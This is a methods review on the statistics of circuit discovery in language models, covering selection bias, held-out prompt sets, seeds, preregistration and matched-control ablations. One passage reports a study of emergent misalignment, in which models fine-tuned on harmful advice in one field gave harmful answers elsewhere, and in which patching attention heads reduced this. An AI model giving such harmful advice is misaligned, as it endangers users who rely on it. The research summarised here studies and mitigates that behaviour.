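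If they are right, averaging scores over mixed templates may describe no single mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about examples that rely on different mechanisms, and proposes grouping the examples before looking for circuits. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but not the other way round.

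Méloux and colleagues found a higher overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they compared circuits from whole datasets. Averages over many prompts can look alike even when the circuits for single prompts differ. Low overlap doesn't prove that two templates rely on different computations, but Wu and colleagues give one example of a practical difference. A circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs on another.

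They also checked whether models trained to have few nonzero parameters use the same circuit for all templates. In these sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may be reusing the same few parts for everything.

The researchers are less worried about the third kind of variation, in faithfulness between individual prompts. For one prompt, the gap between circuit and model was 20 times the model's effect, even though they had searched for a circuit on that prompt alone. Such extreme values mostly occurred where the full model's effect was close to zero, so a small absolute gap became a large ratio.

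### Keeping only the stable connections

If some connections come and go between samples, researchers can try to leave them out. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. They noticed that for GPT-2 small on the two-name task, 9.1 percent of connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative one in others, so it was unclear whether they helped or hurt. The researchers calculated scores on ten bootstrap samples and kept a connection only if the interval

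$$\bar a_e \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{10}}$$

lay entirely on one side of a threshold, where $\bar a_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of its ten scores.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because each bootstrap score is already an average over a full-sized sample, so $\sigma_e$ already estimates the standard error. Dividing it by $\sqrt{10}$ measures only how precisely ten draws estimate the bootstrap average. If the threshold is zero, a connection passes when its mean is 0.62 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, so about half of all connections with no true effect would pass. Using more bootstrap samples would increase that share.

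Filtering alone raised the CPR in all six combinations of model and task on the validation data, but worsened the CMD in four. Nikankin and colleagues used the validation results to choose a method for the CPR, which combined the filter with a new way of assembling the circuit. They then compared it with the standard method on the public test sets.

| Model and task | Change in CPR on validation data | Change in CPR on test data |
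|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two names | +8.4% | +0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5, two names | +14.8% | +10.7% |
| Gemma-2, two names | 0.0% | −2.9% |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | +8.8% | +3.0% |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | +5.7% | +2.0% |
| Gemma-2, science questions | +4.6% | −1.0% |

The change was less favourable on the test data than on the validation data in every row, and the average gain fell from 7 percent to 2 percent. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because the researchers had picked the combination for its validation scores. Without separate test sets, they would have reported the 7 percent gain.

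*Certified Circuits* describes a stricter filter with a mathematical guarantee. The researchers delete each prompt with probability $p$, search for a circuit using the prompts that remain, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the searches include it, and rule it out if more than $\tau$ leave it out. Otherwise they abstain, which also keeps it out of the circuit. The guarantee covers up to $r$ added, removed or exchanged prompts:

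$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

An edited prompt can affect only the searches in which it survives deletion. All $r$ edited prompts disappear together with probability $p^r$, so the edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p^r$. The formula gives the largest $r$ for which a component that starts at $\tau$ still has at least half the votes. For image models, the researchers used $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. At worst, one edit can then lower the share from 0.95 to 0.55 and two can lower it to 0.31, so the largest $r$ is 1.

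The proof shows only that a certified component keeps its majority, which is weaker than the paper's claim that the circuit is guaranteed to stay the same. A component that fell to 0.55 would still have a majority but would no longer pass the threshold of 0.95, so a new run could leave it out.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers used much higher deletion rates and obtained guarantees for 8 to 59 edits. With 100 training prompts per task, a deletion rate of 99 percent leaves one prompt per search on average. A certified connection is then roughly one that the search selects when given almost any single prompt. On held-out prompts of the same kind, certified circuits had 38 to 75 percent fewer connections than ordinary ones and matched their 100 percent accuracy.

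The gains in accuracy are less certain. The largest gain on longer prompts with distracting clauses was from 85 to 91 percent, a difference of six prompts out of 100. The researchers tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ and reported the best for each task and test set, which could explain part of a gain this small. On ImageNet, they report a rise from 83 to 95 percent, but they tested those circuits on the same images they had used to find them. The gains on other image collections are better evidence, such as the rise from 73 to 93 percent on one with unusual settings and poses.

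### Different circuits that perform alike

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, question whether structural differences between circuits matter much. They studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. It should then produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from all four mixed. For each model and condition, the researchers generated three datasets and ran Conmy and colleagues' search on each, which gave 75 circuits in total. They set the cut-off using only the mixed condition and measured accuracy on test prompts not used in the search or the tuning.

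In the largest model, pairs of circuits from the same frequency band had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385. Yet across the five models, circuits were about as accurate on test prompts from another dataset in their band as on those from their own dataset, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. Connections that occurred in at least three of the five conditions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was too unstable to use.

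The less stable connections still improved accuracy. In the largest model, adding the connections found for only one frequency band to those common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by one point. But around 90 percent of the band-specific connections appeared in only one of the three searches. The model seems to have many routes that can do the same work, and each search finds some of them.

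Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts. With accuracies between 86 and 96 percent, circuits whose errors were unrelated would agree this way on about 77 to 92 percent of prompts, so the agreement is weak evidence that the circuits find the answer in the same way. Circuits also did not always transfer well between bands. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92 percent accurate on common words, but circuits from common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the circuits from rarer words.

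Their tests can detect real differences. They trained small transformers to copy under one cue and answer from memory under another, and confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components. The same analysis found differences in structure and performance.

Méloux and colleagues take low overlap as a sign that a circuit from a single dataset is "statistically unreliable and not generalizable". *Certified Circuits* treats components that appear inconsistently as likely artefacts of the data. Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the same instability as a choice among many circuits that work about equally well.

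The evidence on the two sides comes from different tasks and methods. In all but the smallest of the Pythia models, the circuits kept at least 80 percent of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept at most 15 percent, so part of the high error that Méloux and colleagues measured may come from EAP-IG. They also distinguish a noisy estimate, which more prompts would improve, from a case where several circuits fit equally well regardless of the number of prompts. Low overlap between circuits is not enough to determine which is the case.

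Much of the disagreement depends on what a paper claims. Finding another circuit that works as well doesn't contradict the claim that a small part of the model is enough for the behaviour. But a second search that selects different connections is a serious problem for a paper that names particular connections as the mechanism, or that argues a part is unimportant because the first search left it out.

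### What one split and one seed can support

A study with one discovery set, one evaluation set and one seed can give an unbiased estimate of how well its circuit works on new prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't show which components the method would have selected with another discovery set.

Comparisons between circuits are especially risky. In Pythia-410m, circuits from different frequency bands had a mean Jaccard index of 0.430, and circuits from the same band had an index of 0.446, so circuits differed almost as much within a band as between bands. A researcher with only one circuit per band would not see the variation within bands and might conclude that the model processes rare and common words differently.

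Claims about individual components require repeated searches on new samples, and three searches are too few to establish that a component is stable. If a connection appears in all three, the one-sided 95 percent lower confidence limit on its selection probability is only 37 percent, compared with 90 percent if it appears in 30 out of 30. All of these searches should use discovery prompts to keep the evaluation set untouched. Researchers can then keep the connections that most searches select and test the resulting circuit once on the evaluation set. In the Pythia models, combining three searches in this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

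## Three prompt sets and seeds fixed beforehand: the protocols of 2025 and 2026

Identifying particular heads and the connections between them takes two searches, and each can pick up chance features of its prompts. The three-set protocol therefore uses a discovery set to choose the heads, a path-patching set to choose the connections and an evaluation set to measure the result. The protocol combines older precautions from statistics, and each of the recent studies described below follows part of it.

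### From the ranking to a single final run

The full protocol has six steps:

1. Write down the task, the seeds and the final test, including its metric and type of ablation. Generate the prompts and divide them into the three sets.
2. Rank the components on the discovery set and choose a cut-off.
3. Freeze the list of components that pass, so that later results can't add or remove any.
4. Measure the connections among these components on the path-patching set and keep those that pass a cut-off of their own.
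5. Freeze the connections.
6. Run the finished circuit and its comparison sets on the evaluation prompts once, and report the result.

Researchers can use the discovery prompts freely, for example to try several metrics, read individual prompts or move the cut-off, as long as they settle everything before they freeze the list.

The freeze is hard to apply to a search that works backwards from the output, as Wang and colleagues' did, because each round of path patching points to new heads. In that case, researchers can treat the whole backward search as discovery, then measure the connections again on the path-patching set. If they find a missing head only at that stage, they can report it as a lead or return to step 2 and generate new path-patching prompts.

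The final run has to test every claim in the paper. Ablating the chosen heads on the evaluation set shows that the heads matter, but it doesn't show that they influence each other along the chosen connections. To test that, researchers could cut the chosen connections and compare the effect with that of cutting the same number of other connections.

Running the evaluation set once means looking at its results once. If the program crashes before anyone has seen a result, a rerun with the same seeds does no harm. If researchers find a mistake after seeing the results, they should correct it and report both versions, but a clean test then needs new prompts.

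### Why path patching needs its own prompts

A head in GPT-2 small can influence any head in a later layer, which gives 9,504 sender-receiver pairs. Each receiver has three inputs (query, key and value) that researchers can patch separately, so there are 28,512 possible connections between heads alone. Even a list of 26 heads contains up to 325 pairs. If none of these pairs had a true effect and their errors were independent, the largest measured effect would still be about 2.9 standard errors above zero.

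Searching all the connections takes little compute. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper on the CircuitKIT software, that edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection with a single forward and backward pass. But the search still keeps the highest of many scores, so it has the same selection bias as the ranking of heads.

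Reusing the discovery prompts adds to this bias. In the earlier example, an idle head, one of 144, reached the top five with a score of 0.22 nats, although its true effect was zero. Suppose that its effect is the sum of the effects of four paths to later heads, with independent errors of equal size. The head's standard error is 0.1, so each path's is $0.1/\sqrt{4} = 0.05$. The four path scores on the discovery prompts must add up to 0.22, so they average 0.055 even before selection, and picking the best of the four adds about another 0.05.

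| Prompts on which the researcher measures the best of the four paths | Average score in nats | Standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| The discovery prompts again, also used to pick the path | 0.11 | 2.1 |
| New prompts, also used to pick the path | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| New prompts, after picking the path on others | 0 | 0 |

The best path of a head with no real effect would typically pass an ordinary significance test on the discovery prompts. The head was on the list because it happened to score well on those prompts, and its connections then score well on them for the same reason.

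The last row holds regardless of how the researcher chose the path, so two sets are enough for an unbiased final figure. The purpose of the path-patching set is to keep chance connections out of the circuit. Without it, researchers may build an explanation around connections that fail on the evaluation set, when it is too late to choose better ones.

### What the seeds decide

A circuit study makes several kinds of random draws, and each can have its own seed.

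| Random draw | What changes with another seed |
|---|---|
| Prompt generation | The names, objects and templates in the data |
| Division into sets | Which prompts choose the circuit and which test it |
| Counterfactual partners | The replacement activations, and so every measured effect |
| Control draws | The comparison heads |
| Bootstrap draws | The ends of the confidence interval, slightly |
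| Text sampling | The responses, if the model writes freely |

Suppose a researcher runs the final test with five equally good seeds and reports the highest result. If the errors are independent, the highest of the five results is on average 1.16 standard errors too high. If the true effect is 0.30 nats and the standard error is 0.1, the reported effect will average about 0.42 nats.

The risk of a false positive grows as well. If there is no effect and each run has a 5 percent chance of appearing significant, the chance that at least one of five does is

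$$1 - 0.95^5 \approx 0.23$$

Half of these errors would point in the unwanted direction, but a researcher who would publish only a positive effect still has a 12 percent chance of finding one by chance, instead of 2.5 percent. Someone who reruns the program after each disappointing result, perhaps suspecting a bug, and stops at the first good one faces the same risk without intending to deceive anyone.

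The inflation is smaller if the runs share most of their error. When five runs use the same prompts and differ only in their counterfactual partners, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. The best result is then about 0.5 standard errors too high instead of 1.16. Changing only the bootstrap seed barely matters, since it changes the interval and not the estimate. Fixing seeds in advance therefore matters most for those that select the prompts.

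Fixing a seed beforehand prevents this kind of choice, while averaging over several seeds reduces the error. The mean of five independent runs has a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt{5} = 0.045$ nats, so a researcher who has done five runs gains more by reporting their average than by picking one. The researcher also has to fix the number of seeds in advance, because otherwise they can keep adding runs until the average looks good.

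The meaning of the average depends on what the seeds change. If they only change which prompts are used to evaluate a frozen circuit, five runs of 100 prompts are equivalent to one run of 500. If each seed also starts a new search, the average describes the search method, as with cross-validation.

A fixed seed can even leak test examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined data for testing written explanations of features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a model. One language model writes the explanation from some examples, and another uses it to make predictions about other examples. The open-source program delphi resets its random generator to the same seed before drawing each group of examples. As a result, the model writing the explanation was given 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature.

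On Neuronpedia, a website that stores such tests, the scoring model judges whether marked words fit the explanation. According to Chen's reconstruction of the code, the program reset the seed before marking each example in which the feature was inactive, so the marks fell in the same positions every time, although they were supposed to be random. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving every draw a different seed and checking the finished sets for duplicates.

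### What the sets may not share

The generator of Wang and colleagues has 15 templates and 100 names. If a researcher draws 100 discovery sentences and 100 evaluation sentences from it, the two sets will share few sentences, if any. But about 87 percent of the names in the evaluation sentences will also appear in the discovery set, which will probably contain all 15 templates. Any peculiarity of those names and templates can influence both the search and the test.

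| What differs between the sets | What a good result supports | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Rows only | The circuit works on new combinations of known parts | Effects of particular names and wordings |
| Rows and names | It works for new names | Effects of particular wordings |
| Templates as well | It works for new wordings | Habits of whoever wrote the templates |
| Source items, such as the question or passage behind a prompt | It works on new material | Features of the whole dataset |

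Shared templates can leave most of the selection bias in place. Suppose the heads have no effect on average over all possible templates, but each head happens to help on some and hurt on others. As in the earlier example, prompts have a standard deviation of 1 nat, and two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. With 100 discovery prompts from 10 templates, a head's average score has variance

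$$\frac{0.2}{10} + \frac{0.8}{100} = 0.028$$

The first term comes from the choice of templates and makes up 71 percent of the total, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.167 nats. If errors are independent between heads, the top five of 144 would average about 0.37 nats on the discovery set. On new rows from the same 10 templates, they would still average about 0.26, because the template effects are the same. On new templates, they would average zero. The 0.26 figure is correct for those 10 templates, but a reader could easily mistake it for a result about the task.

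To prevent this, researchers can divide the templates or source items before generating the prompts. This is harder with few templates, since a set with only three gives a very uncertain estimate for new wordings.

Replacement activations can also carry errors from one prompt set to the next. If the search and the final test both replace a head's output with its average over the same 50 reference prompts, a chance error in that average affects the head's score in both. Using separate reference prompts for each step removes this shared error.

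### How ObserverBench chose eight heads

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests whether estimates of a model's internal workings are good enough to choose an intervention. One of its tasks required a set of attention heads in the language model Qwen2.5-7B that demonstrably affect copying, and Erramilli describes an unusually detailed procedure for selecting them.

Each prompt contains three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeats one of the letters. After the second "B", the model should prefer "blue" to "red" and "green". The measure compares the logit of the right word, $\ell_t$, with those of the two wrong ones, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$:

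$$M = \ell_t - \log\frac{e^{\ell_1} + e^{\ell_2}}{2}$$

The plan required the intact model to choose the right word among the three on at least 95 percent of prompts. It did so on 92.97 percent, so Erramilli stopped the run before looking at any attention or ablation results.

For the second attempt, Erramilli generated new prompts and kept the threshold, but restricted the study to eligible prompts, on which the model chose the right word and $M$ was at least $\log 4$. This minimum gives the right word at least two thirds of the probability shared by the three candidates. Discovery prompts also had to give consistent results under two implementations of the attention calculation.

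The model is right on every eligible prompt, so the study can identify heads that support copying when the model already scores the right word higher by a clear margin, but not heads that explain its failures. Without the filter, the right word was the model's top choice from its whole vocabulary only 24.45 percent of the time. Erramilli set the conditions before seeing any results on heads, and so couldn't have adjusted them to favour particular heads. Reporting the failed first run also lets readers see what changed.

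Erramilli assigned 3,072 new prompts to separate banks before scoring them, and 2,612 proved usable. Of these, 1,536 went into banks for reference activations, discovery, head fitting, confirmation and two later stages of the benchmark. Erramilli selected them by sorting the usable prompts by hash, a number that looks random but is always the same for a given text. This order is arbitrary, and the model's scores can't influence it.

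A hash order doesn't depend on the order of the prompts in a file or on how often the program has used its random generator. But it is no safer than a seed if researchers can try several hash functions and keep the one they like. It also separates near-duplicates, because changing one letter gives an unrelated number. To keep all the prompts from a template together, researchers have to hash the template's name instead.

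The selection then had four steps:

1. Rank all 784 heads on the discovery bank by how much more attention they pay to the right word than to the wrong ones.
2. Ablate each of the top 32 separately on the head-fitting bank.
3. Keep eight heads, with at most two from any layer, according to the lower end of each head's bootstrap interval.
4. Ablate the eight together on 256 confirmation prompts and compare them with matched control heads.

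The second and third steps form a new search, which has its own prompts for the same reason that path patching should. Using the lower end of the interval favours heads with a reliable effect over those with a high but uncertain average. This makes the choice depend less on chance, but the eight selected heads probably still score somewhat too high on the head-fitting bank, so the confirmation bank is needed to measure their effect.

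On the confirmation prompts, ablating the eight heads lowered $M$ by an average of 3.45, compared with 0.17 for the control heads (95 percent interval for the difference: 3.05 to 3.52). A fall of 3.45 makes the right word about 32 times less probable relative to the average of the two wrong ones. The effect was also much larger for the chosen heads than for the controls when the ablation replaced their outputs with zeros instead of averages.

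This is strong evidence that the eight heads matter, but weaker evidence about the others. Erramilli ranked the heads by attention and never tested the individual effects of the other 752, some of which might influence copying without attending to the right word. The study also doesn't trace connections. All the prompts have the same basic format, with two sequence lengths and two distances between the repeated letters, so the confirmation bank only tests new prompts in that format.

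### What smaller splits leave exposed

Other recent studies use simpler designs, and their weak points differ. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025) compared the circuits a model uses to answer the same question about an image and about a text. Haseeb and Tahir (*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, 2026) studied models that gave harmful answers in several fields after being trained on harmful advice in a different one. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, 2026) edited Gemma 4 models that get stuck repeating themselves in long lists. *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the cue study discussed earlier, is an example of overlapping sets.

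| Study | Search | Further choices | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Discovery prompts for each task | Evaluation prompts | The same evaluation prompts |
| Haseeb and Tahir | 50 prompts | 10 prompts | 9 prompts, 16 responses each |
| Lazaridis and colleagues | Captured responses with loops | 8 prompts, seeds 0 to 7 | 6 other prompts, seeds 8 to 15 |
| *Many Biases, One Circuit* | Answers that changed under a cue | None described for the main test | Held-out answers, with some overlap in Llama |

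Nikankin and colleagues ranked components on the discovery prompts and measured faithfulness on the evaluation prompts. Each prompt in both sets had a randomly chosen counterfactual partner. They tried circuits of 102 sizes and used the smallest with a faithfulness above 80 percent. By this description, the evaluation prompts helped set the size of the circuit. A circuit whose true faithfulness is slightly below 80 percent could measure above it by chance, so the faithfulness reported for the chosen circuits is probably a little too high. The inflation should be small, because circuits of neighbouring sizes have nearly the same components and therefore similar errors. Measuring the chosen circuits on a third set of prompts would have removed it.

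Haseeb and Tahir work with three prompt sets. They use the 50 discovery prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that separates harmful from harmless responses, and to rank heads by their contribution to it. The 10 validation prompts help them choose the layer in which to measure that contribution, a different purpose from that of a path-patching set. For the final test, they replace the outputs of the top five heads in each trained model with those of the original model, using the same sampling seeds with and without the replacement.

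In the model trained on medical advice, the share of harmful responses fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent. The 95 percent bootstrap interval for the fall is 5.6 to 27.1 percentage points, or about 3 to 30 after a correction for having only nine prompts. Both intervals exclude zero, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The share fell further in the other two models, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent for financial advice and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent for extreme sports.

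The medical model also wrote both the harmless and the harmful response for each of the 69 prompts. Haseeb and Tahir used these responses to rank the heads in all three models, and they acknowledge that this may favour the medical model's way of writing. The share of harmful responses is less prone to this bias because each model writes its own responses in that test.

The clearest example of a result that shrank on held-out data comes from Lazaridis and colleagues, who reversed the sign of one neuron's output in the smallest model. On the eight prompts and eight seeds used to choose the edit, the number of loops fell from 13 to 0 in 128 responses. On held-out prompts and seeds, it fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 responses, because the edit removed five loops but caused three new ones (exact McNemar test, p = 0.73). Editing two neurons reduced the number from 6 to 1.

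The final selected edits in the four models reduced loops from 51 to 6 in 512 responses on the development data (88 percent) and from 46 to 12 in 384 responses on the held-out data (74 percent). Selection bias could explain part of the gap, although the two groups of prompts also differ.

The researchers used new seeds to generate new responses, but four of the six held-out prompts paraphrase ones used in development. All the loops in the held-out test occurred on those four. The other two prompts never caused loops, even before the edits, so they can't show whether the edits prevent loops on unfamiliar tasks.

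When Lazaridis and colleagues resampled whole prompts, the overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with an interval of 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each model separately included zero. When they had treated responses as the unit, the intervals for two of the models were clearly positive. In a later experiment with Qwen3.5-4B, they developed an edit on 140 prompts and tested it on 400 others. Loops fell from 181 to 104 by one detector and from 74 to 42 by another. This is better evidence that an edit can work on prompts that weren't used to select it.

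The overlap in *Many Biases, One Circuit* is easier to assess because the paper discloses its size, two in ten of Llama's held-out answer changes. The top eight heads reversed between 69 and 92 percent of the held-out changes in three models. In the worst case, the heads reversed all of the reused changes. If $R$ is the total share reversed, the share among the other eight in ten is then at least

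$$\frac{R - 0.2}{0.8}$$

This is 61 percent if Llama was at the bottom of the range and 90 percent if it was at the top. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8 percent, so the overlap can't explain the main finding.

Another experiment in the same study has a less obvious overlap. The researchers added a direction to a base model's activations, and the model then followed misleading cues on 87 percent of 120 test items. None of these items had been used to compute the direction, but 45 shared a question with one that had. Even if the model followed the cue on all 45, it must have done so on about 79 percent of the other 75. In a stricter test, the researchers left out an entire type of cue when selecting the heads. In both models, the heads still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the answer changes caused by that type.

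### Writing the plan down

Readers usually have to trust that researchers chose the seeds and cut-offs before seeing the results. Before obtaining any results from the model, Erramilli recorded the code and settings in a private commit, which is a saved version of a project with a date and a record of what changed. The commit can help researchers reconstruct the order of events, but nobody outside the project can check it, and its author can alter the date. Erramilli states that the record is "not an independent preregistration."

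Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues for it in experiments that treat language models like participants in a psychology study. Such experiments are easy to repeat and leave researchers many choices. In a simulation, Vaccaro tested whether an irrelevant number influences a model's estimates, using 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices. The measured influence ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by choosing which results to report.

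The paper is about behaviour, not internal mechanisms, but circuit studies are also inexpensive to run and involve many choices. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the seeds, the rules for excluding responses and the main statistical test. They also state how many versions they tried in pilot experiments. The equivalent for a circuit study would include every metric and ablation tried on the discovery set, the rule for freezing the heads and the division of prompt templates between sets.

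Evidence that preregistration works comes mainly from research on people. Vaccaro cites a project that repeated published psychology studies and found significant results in only 36 percent of the replications, compared with 97 percent of the original studies. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Less selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who preregister may also choose different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preregistration.

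Preregistration is also harder to verify in interpretability than in studies of people, where the data don't exist until the participants have taken part and others can often confirm when that was. Anyone can download GPT-2 small and run an experiment before registering the plan for it. A researcher could also register several plans and mention only the successful one. An outside group could hold the evaluation prompts, as the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark do, or researchers could take the evaluation seed from a public random draw held after registration.

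A preregistered test can still be weak. Chen had found that flaws in stored test data could raise the scores of explanations, and preregistered a test of whether the flaws also changed the ranking of features. Chen would conclude that they did if the scores correlated more strongly with the flaw than with scores on cleaner data. The correlations were 0.51 with the flaw and 0.73 with the cleaner scores, so Chen reported that the test had not shown harm to the ranking. Fixing the rule beforehand made it difficult to reinterpret this result as a success. But the test covered only 49 features and one scoring model, and Chen didn't check whether it could detect a partial change in the ranking.

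Under Vaccaro's template, researchers label each analysis as confirmatory, if it tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, or exploratory, if it looks for new ones. The three-set protocol makes the same distinction with data, since exploration on the discovery set is unrestricted. Both leave room for unplanned findings, which addresses a common objection that fixed plans suit interpretability badly because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they find it. A plan written too early could commit them to the wrong metric or stop them from following up a surprise.

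*Many Biases, One Circuit* tests whether swapping attention patterns in six layers between two versions of a model, taken from successive stages of training, also swaps their sensitivity to cues. The researchers required these six layers to have more than twice the effect of the strongest random set of layers. In one of the two model families, the six layers did not meet this threshold.

Afterwards, the researchers noticed that the random sets with large effects included a layer with an important head. They then fixed new controls that avoided this layer, and all 20 random sets had small effects. Investigating the unexpected result improved the experiment. The paper also reports the failed rule, so readers know that the explanation came after the first result.

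Calling an inflated effect exploratory doesn't make it smaller, and a reader may remember the number without the label. This is a reason to test the finding again, and the work required depends on the prompts. Researchers with a sentence generator can explore freely, freeze an unexpected finding and test it on several hundred new prompts the same day. If they have only 69 carefully reviewed prompts, a new test takes much more work, and the finding may have to remain unconfirmed until someone writes more.

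## Testing chosen heads against matched controls on held-out prompts, 2026

Researchers compare the chosen heads with controls on the same held-out prompts because an effect can be free of selection bias and still be no larger than the effect of ablating other heads. Ablating almost any head may do some damage, and with enough prompts even slight damage is clearly above zero. In Huang's study of GPT-2 small, ablating a randomly picked head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.029 nats on average.

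Controls drawn at random from the whole model aren't always enough. Some layers are more sensitive to ablation than others, so a chosen set from a sensitive layer could have a larger effect than most random sets even if its heads were typical of that layer. Layer-matched controls avoid this problem because they have as many heads from each layer as the chosen set. For ObserverBench, Erramilli took each control from the chosen head's layer and selected it by its attention and the size of its output, not by the effect of ablating it. A researcher who selected controls by their effects could decide how strong the chosen heads looked.

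Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also ablated every head in the layers concerned to measure the most damage possible. One small model correctly recalled a code word from earlier in a text 84.3 percent of the time. Ablating four chosen heads in its first layer cut this to 15.1 percent, while ablating four others in the same layer left it at 84.7 percent. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer cut it to 12.9 percent, so ablating the chosen four caused nearly all of the drop seen when the whole layer was ablated.

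### Counting the random sets that do as well

Suppose that the ranking on the discovery prompts carries no information about the heads' effects on the held-out prompts. The chosen set is then no different from a random one, so its score and the scores of $B$ random controls are $B+1$ draws from the same distribution. The chosen set is equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. If $k$ controls score at least as high, it ranks $k+1$ from the top, and the probability of ranking at least that high is

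$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

Ties count against the chosen set, which can only raise the p-value.

As with random sign flips, $p$ is never zero, because even if none of the 1,000 sampled controls does as well as the chosen heads, one of the 481 million possible sets of five heads might. With only one control, $p$ can't be below one half. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* attributes this kind of test to Dwass and notes that its error rate is exactly 5 percent when $0.05(B+1)$ is a whole number, as with 19, 99 or 999 controls.

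The derivation requires prompts that were not used to rank the heads. On the ranking prompts, almost no control could match the top five, so $p$ would be about 0.001 even for the 144 idle heads.

Controls that exclude the chosen heads don't quite fit the derivation either. Suppose a researcher picks one head at random from a layer of 12. The probability that it is the strongest in the layer is 1 in 12, or 0.083. When it is, all 1,000 controls come from the 11 weaker heads, so $p$ is 0.001. Drawing more controls doesn't help, because they come from the same 11 heads.

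Huang reports both this p-value, which measures how unusual the chosen heads are on a fixed set of prompts, and a bootstrap that resamples the prompts while keeping the heads fixed.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang divided the 200 copying prompts into two sets of 100 before computing any head's effect. GPT-2 small completed 199 of the 200 correctly. Accuracy could therefore stay the same when an ablation made the model less confident, so Huang used the log-probability of the correct word instead.

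On the discovery half, three of the five heads whose ablation reduced performance most were in layer 0, one was in layer 1, and one was in layer 11, the last layer. On the held-out half, ablating one of these heads lowered the correct word's log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats, which cuts its probability by about a third. Huang repeated the procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads.

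| Fall in log-probability, in nats | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads (95 percent interval over prompts) | 0.412 (0.353 to 0.474) | 0.586 (0.511 to 0.661) |
| Random controls (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.029 (−0.033 to 0.113) | 0.080 (−0.026 to 0.231) |
| Layer-matched controls (5th to 95th percentile) | 0.051 (0.001 to 0.098) | 0.054 (−0.017 to 0.128) |

In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 random sets or 1,000 layer-matched sets reached the chosen heads' effect of 0.412, so both p-values are 1/1,001. This is the lowest value possible with 1,000 control sets, so the distance from the controls is more informative than $p$. The layer-matched average is about an eighth of the chosen heads' effect, so the choice of layers explains little of that effect.

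Huang built the controls from the 144 single-head effects and ran no further ablations. The test therefore compares averages of five separate ablations, and removing all five heads together could do more or less damage than these averages suggest. About one random set in six contains at least one of the chosen heads, and these heads account for roughly half of the random average of 0.029. The layer-matched sets exclude the chosen heads and never use the same head twice, because a single head in layer 0 could otherwise be matched to all three chosen heads there.

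Heads that matter for copying might matter for every task. To check, Huang ablated the same heads on 200 addition problems and subtracted the fall on addition from the fall on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so the heads' effect on addition was about 0.27 nats, two thirds of their effect on copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives $p = 0.078$.

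Another set of control draws would probably not have changed that conclusion. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a paper on protein structures that uses the same kind of test, gives the variance of such a p-value as roughly $p(1-p)/(B+1)$. The standard error for Huang's result is therefore about 0.008, so the p-value is more than three standard errors from 0.05.

Huang committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 prompts per task and reported it regardless of the outcome. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose from 0.078 to 0.274, while $p$ for the comparisons with both controls on copying stayed at 0.001. Using more prompts gives a more precise estimate of each head's effect, but it doesn't make the five heads stand out from the controls if their effects are ordinary. The first result may have depended partly on the particular prompts, and without the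 rerun readers could easily have taken it as nearly significant.

The addition task is also hard to compare with the copying task because GPT-2 small got every sum wrong. It gave the correct answer a typical probability of about 1 in 1,700, compared with 0.44 for the correct word in the copying task, so a fall of 0.27 nats may not represent the same kind of damage in both. In DistilGPT2, which also got every sum wrong, the difference was 0.492 nats, with $p = 0.001$. Huang concludes that the five heads in GPT-2 small affect copying more than matched controls do, but does not claim that they are specific to copying or that they carry out the copying themselves.

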